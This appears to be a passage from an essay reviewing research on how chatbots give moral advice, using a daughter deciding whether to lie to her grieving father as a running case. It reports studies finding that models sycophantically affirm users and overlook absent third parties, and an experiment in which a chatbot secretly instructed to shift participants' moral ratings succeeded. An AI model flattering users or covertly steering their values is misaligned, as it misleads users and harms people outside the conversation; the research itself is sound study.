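Consistency has its own drawback when millions of people consult the same model. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that models favour what is statistically typical, that people absorb this into their own speech and reasoning, and that the narrowing then reinforces itself. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) discusses the same risk for values, since models may consistently amplify some and suppress others. If the model gives every daughter answer A, families may gradually stop trying B and C. A later survey would find A more popular, and a developer could cite that result to support the original choice of A.

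Russo and colleagues found that models already tend towards majority opinion on divisive dilemmas. Competition between companies may do little to counter this. Ali and colleagues cite research showing that preferences varied much less among 21 leading models than among 15,000 people in five countries.

Hedden and Raghavan defend uniform algorithms against many criticisms, focusing mainly on hiring. One common complaint is that a single algorithm would shut the same people out of every job. They reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without a job whether firms use one algorithm or many. This reply doesn't apply to advice, because there is no fixed number of good answers.

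They take more seriously the objection that uniformity prevents people from learning. In their simulation, 1,000 people in turn choose between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks whichever has done better so far. When everyone sees the same record, a few early failures can make them all abandon the better option. Groups that keep separate records more often find out between them which option is better. Similarly, if every family follows A, nobody will discover that C would have calmed more fathers.

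This is a good argument for variety among families but a weaker one for random advice, because someone has to record what happened to each father, and a chatbot usually doesn't find out. A trial in which families knowingly agreed to try different approaches would be more informative.

Uniform advice also concentrates mistakes. Suppose exactly one of A and B is wrong, and each is equally likely to be. If 100 daughters all hear A, there is an even chance that all 100 get bad advice. If half hear A and half hear B, exactly 50 do. The expected number is 50 either way, so the choice depends on how much worse it is for everyone to err together. However, a mistake made everywhere may be easier to notice and correct, as Hedden and Raghavan argue about discrimination by a single hiring algorithm.

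They also show that one algorithm can combine the knowledge of many. In simulations with 1,000 job candidates, a shared ranking that averaged the separate firms' estimates selected the best candidates. An expert's conditional answer to the daughter could pool many carers' experience in a similar way. Pooling works for facts such as how often grief eases, but not for the value of honesty.

### Answers fitted to the user's values

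A model that follows the user's stated values avoids both difficulties. Two sisters may get different advice, but their stated values explain the difference, and users with different outlooks don't all get the same verdict. The danger is that the model only confirms what each user already believes.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models contradicted that judgement in 51 percent of cases.

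In an experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed them or didn't. Those who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent better and trusted it more. Training a model on preference data from users like these would teach it to affirm them.

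The affirming chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. This matters for the daughter because her father isn't part of the conversation. If she writes that she can't bear to upset him, a model that adapts to her may focus on sparing her distress and not ask about his.

A model can follow someone's values and still object to their plan. If the daughter says she prizes honesty but intends to say "at the shops", an answer faithful to her values would point out the conflict. A developer can train for this by writing reference answers in which the user's stated values count against the user's plan. Agreeing with every plan would be easier for a model to learn, and users would probably prefer it.

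The obvious alternative to affirming a user's views is to present several. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares the two approaches, using one chatbot that supports the user's views and a neutral one that presents multiple perspectives without taking sides. As the title indicates, the agreeable chatbot made people's interactions with each other feel harder and less satisfying.

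### What moral advice does to people's judgements

These choices matter more if a chatbot's moral advice influences users, and Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) provided early evidence that it does in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. They then showed each participant one of these answers and asked them to judge a trolley problem. The advice changed participants' judgements, and knowing that it came from a chatbot made little difference. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but their judgements still differed according to which advice they had read.

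The experiment was limited because its analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified both the advice and its source, and because they read a transcript instead of holding a conversation.

A follow-up study, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), tested whether the chatbot's arguments were responsible for the effect. It asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. The table shows how many said yes after reading advice attributed to ChatGPT.

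| | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| **With an argument** | 70% | 27% |
| **Without an argument** | 77% | 23% |

The argument made no statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. If so, adding good reasons to a reference answer that gives only one verdict won't do much to protect users from its influence.

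On these figures, if a model sampled its answers so that half of users got each recommendation with an argument, a survey would find a nearly even split, with just under half approving of pushing. But approval would differ by 43 points between the two groups because of a random draw. Sampling can therefore keep a population's opinions varied while making individual opinions more arbitrary. A model that always gave the same advice would move everyone in one direction.

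Trolley problems may exaggerate the effect, since few people have a personal stake in them. In studies with 1,925 participants, Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, though some decisions were resistant to it, including those based on negative emotions. The daughter, who has seen her father grieve, might be harder to sway than someone considering a trolley problem.

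More recent experiments tested whether the influence lasts. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from overall consequences. Each version strengthened the kind of thinking it argued from. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination towards rules and 0.98 in their inclination towards consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. The dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may have remembered earlier verdicts.

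A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the chatbot also affected views on topics it had never raised. People who had talked to the rule-based version became more inclined towards rules, and this was linked to lower support for ten of 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights and gun restrictions. Lyu and colleagues think people who focus on rules are warier of endorsing any change that might violate a value. The link comes from a statistical model of how the chatbot affected policy views through people's moral inclinations, which is weaker evidence than a fall in overall support. It still suggests that a reference answer about lying to a father could affect users' views on quite different subjects.

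Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied deliberate persuasion. Their 53 participants rated how immoral certain acts were, from 1 to 9, and discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency on acts a participant had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts rated below 5. Among those who returned after two weeks, ratings in the lenient condition had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. In the strict condition, which had only 26 participants, they had risen from 3.2 to 4.7. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

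Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, which would look like successful persuasion here. The neutral condition is a poor check on this because its average was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this explanation out with further analyses. They also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because participants rated both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That evidence is indirect, since people can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to persuade them.

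Telling people that advice came from a chatbot did little to reduce its influence in the 2023 trolley experiment, so disclosure alone is unlikely to protect users. The researchers preferred a chatbot that gives arguments on both sides with a caveat, and suggested that users learn to ask for alternative arguments. An answer that presents several views would supply those arguments without the user having to ask. The trolley experiments compared only one-sided recommendations, so they don't show whether a user who read the case for several answers would be any less swayed by whichever came first.
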